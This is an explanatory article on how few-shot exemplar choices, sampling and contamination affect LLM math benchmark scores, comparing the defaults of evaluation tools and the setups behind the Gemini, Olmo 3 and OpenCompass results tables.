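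OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has no single default setup. Its *Dataset Selection and Configuration* says a dataset can have several settings files, which may give different results. Each file specifies no exemplars, a fixed set or a random draw, usually from the training questions. For MATH, OpenCompass recommends one file for ordinary scoring and another for scoring by a language model. "Evaluated with OpenCompass" therefore doesn't identify the setup, but the settings file's name usually does, because it includes the number of exemplars and a code that distinguishes the versions.

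OLMES, a written standard from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), specifies five fixed exemplars per task. People picked them from the training questions for quality and for a balance of answer letters. The 2024 version covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks but not the three mathematics benchmarks. Ai2's later tests of its own models include mathematics, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists eight human-written exemplars for GSM8K and four for MATH.

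The table compares these defaults with those of EvalScope and Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Code | GSM8K | MATH | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 5 random or 8 fixed, depending on the task | 4 fixed | Depends on the task |
| OpenCompass | Depends on the settings file | Depends on the settings file | Depends on the settings file |
| OLMES (2024) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
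| *Olmo 3* | 8 human-written | 4 human-written | – |
| Inspect Evals | 10 random, with a fixed seed | 0 | Chain-of-thought instruction |
| EvalScope | 4 | – | 4 in the question's language |

None of the listed defaults is one exemplar, so an evaluator who wants a one-shot score has to set the number to one. The exemplar may still be chosen at random. In lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluator can prevent this by writing the exemplar into the task file.

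The number of exemplars a program displays can also be wrong, so the reliable check is to read the prompt. A task file in the harness can override the number shown in the results table. In OpenCompass' *Chain of Thought*, the sample one-shot prompt has an exemplar about Mark's basketball team typed directly into the template, so the part of the program that selects exemplars isn't used for it.

Solutions in GSM8K's training set end with four hash signs and the number, so an exemplar copied unchanged from it has that answer format. A rule that looks only for "The answer is" would miss answers in that format.

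### The Gemini launch table

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) shows how much the setup could vary within one table. These are its GSM8K scores from December 2023.

| Model | Score | Setup given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | Majority vote over 32 samples |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | Fine-tuning and five chain-of-thought exemplars |
| Claude 2 | 88.0% | Zero-shot |
| Gemini Pro | 86.5% | Majority vote over 32 samples |
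| Inflection-2 | 81.4% | Eight exemplars |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.0% | Five exemplars |
| Grok 1 | 62.9% | Eight exemplars |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | Five exemplars |
| Llama 2 | 56.8% | Five exemplars |

The nine scores come from five different setups. Gemini Ultra leads GPT-4 by 2.4 points, but only Gemini's score used voting. Voting added nearly 16 points in Shi and colleagues' test. It would probably have added much less to GPT-4's 92%, but it could easily account for the 2.4-point gap. GPT-4 also had an advantage, since "fine-tuning" here means extra training on solved problems.

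On MMLU, Google ran both models with the same method, sampling 32 chains of thought, and Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.04% to 87.29%. With five ordinary exemplars instead, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. On MATH, both models had four exemplars and Gemini Ultra led by only 0.3 points, which another set of exemplars could easily reverse.

### What recent reports disclose

*OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of 52 models on six benchmarks, including AIME 2025, but not the prompts, the number of exemplars or the spread. The table below compares what it reports with what the main results table of *Gemini* and the evaluation table of *Olmo 3* report.

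| Detail | *Gemini*, GSM8K | *Olmo 3*, GSM8K | Cao and colleagues, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exemplars | For seven of nine models | 8 | Not given |
| Who wrote them | Not given | People | Not given |
| Samples per question | 32 for Gemini models | 8 | Not given |
| Temperature | Not given | 0.6 | Not given |
| Output limit | Not given | 512 tokens | Not given |
| Spread between exemplars | Not given | Not given | Not given |

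A reader can sometimes work out a missing detail from the scores. Each of the 52 AIME scores in Cao and colleagues' table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 960, after rounding. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each model almost certainly attempted every problem 32 times. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale leads GLM-5 by 96.04% to 95.83%, or two answers out of 960. Even with 32 attempts per problem, a reader can't tell whether that order would hold with a different prompt or 30 different problems.

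OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results* gives some of the other settings for the leaderboard that supplied these scores. It lists a temperature of 0.6 and output limits of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens as common values, and names the language model that checks the answers. The team changes the setup over time and updates existing scores to match, so anyone who cites a score should record the date and save a copy of the settings file.

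Unlike these tables, Yandex's report on its base model discloses how the team chose its worked examples. But it gives too little detail about the length of the rationales for anyone to reproduce its comparison of short and long ones.

### Checking a published lead

When a report puts one model ahead of another, readers should first check whether both had the same prompt and the same number of samples. If they didn't, as with GSM8K in the Gemini table, the lead reflects the model and setup together. A shared prompt can still favour one model if someone wrote or tuned it for that model's family. According to the harness's notes for its GSM8K tasks, one version copies Meta's own prompt format for Llama. That version is the right choice for reproducing Meta's scores, but in a comparison of Llama with Qwen it gives Llama the format its developer selected, so the evaluator should also run a format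 that neither developer chose.

The lead should also be larger than the amount it would change with another exemplar. Reports that give a spread usually give one for each model, not for the lead. If the two models' standard deviations are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard deviation of the lead is between |*s*₁ − *s*₂| and *s*₁ + *s*₂. It is smallest if the same exemplars help both models and largest if the exemplars that help one hurt the other.

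Suppose Model A from the sample entry is compared with a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The standard deviation of the lead is then between 0.4 and 2.4 points. With one exemplar, a 5-point lead would exceed two standard deviations even if the standard deviation were 2.4 points, but a 3-point lead might not. Without a published spread, a reader has no good reason to trust a lead of two or three points from a single exemplar.

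A zero-shot comparison is another useful check for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The ranking of R1-8B and R1-32B on AIME 2024 reversed when the prompt included exemplars, so neither result supports a general claim about which model is better. A reversal is less informative for base models, because a zero-shot prompt may not make the task clear.

### Overlap with test or training data

If the exemplar is also a test question, the prompt contains that question's answer. This hardly affects a GSM8K score, but it can add about 3 points on a 30-question AIME. Some datasets have no separate training questions, so a program that draws exemplars from them may pick a test question. For AIME, an evaluator can avoid this by taking the exemplar from another year's competition.

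The risk is much greater with retrieval, which can find a near copy of every test question, so evaluators should search the whole exemplar pool for long passages that also appear in the test questions. This search misses translations. For example, if the pool includes GSM8K test questions, the search won't flag the English original of a Swahili MGSM question, even though it comes with the solution.

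Overlap with a model's training data is harder to check. According to OpenCompass, the most direct method is to compare the test questions with the training data, but developers often publish only the model's weights. One alternative in OpenCompass uses imitation GSM8K questions from the Skywork model's developers. If a model assigns a much higher probability to the real test questions than to the imitations, the real ones were probably in its training data.

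Well-known exemplars are probably in the training data of most current models, because GSM8K's training problems have been public since 2021 and Wei and colleagues' exemplars since 2022. This matters when comparing two models if one has learned the exemplar much better than the other. An evaluator can test for this by changing the names and numbers in several familiar exemplars, correcting the solutions to match, and running both models again. If the higher-scoring model's score consistently drops more than the other's, having learned the originals better may explain part of its lead.

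Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 held back some benchmarks until development was over. The team warns that it can't guarantee the other models in its comparison were developed without those benchmarks, and recommends that every developer declare which benchmarks it used during development. It would be useful for developers to declare their exemplars too, because an exemplar used throughout development may suit the final model unusually well.
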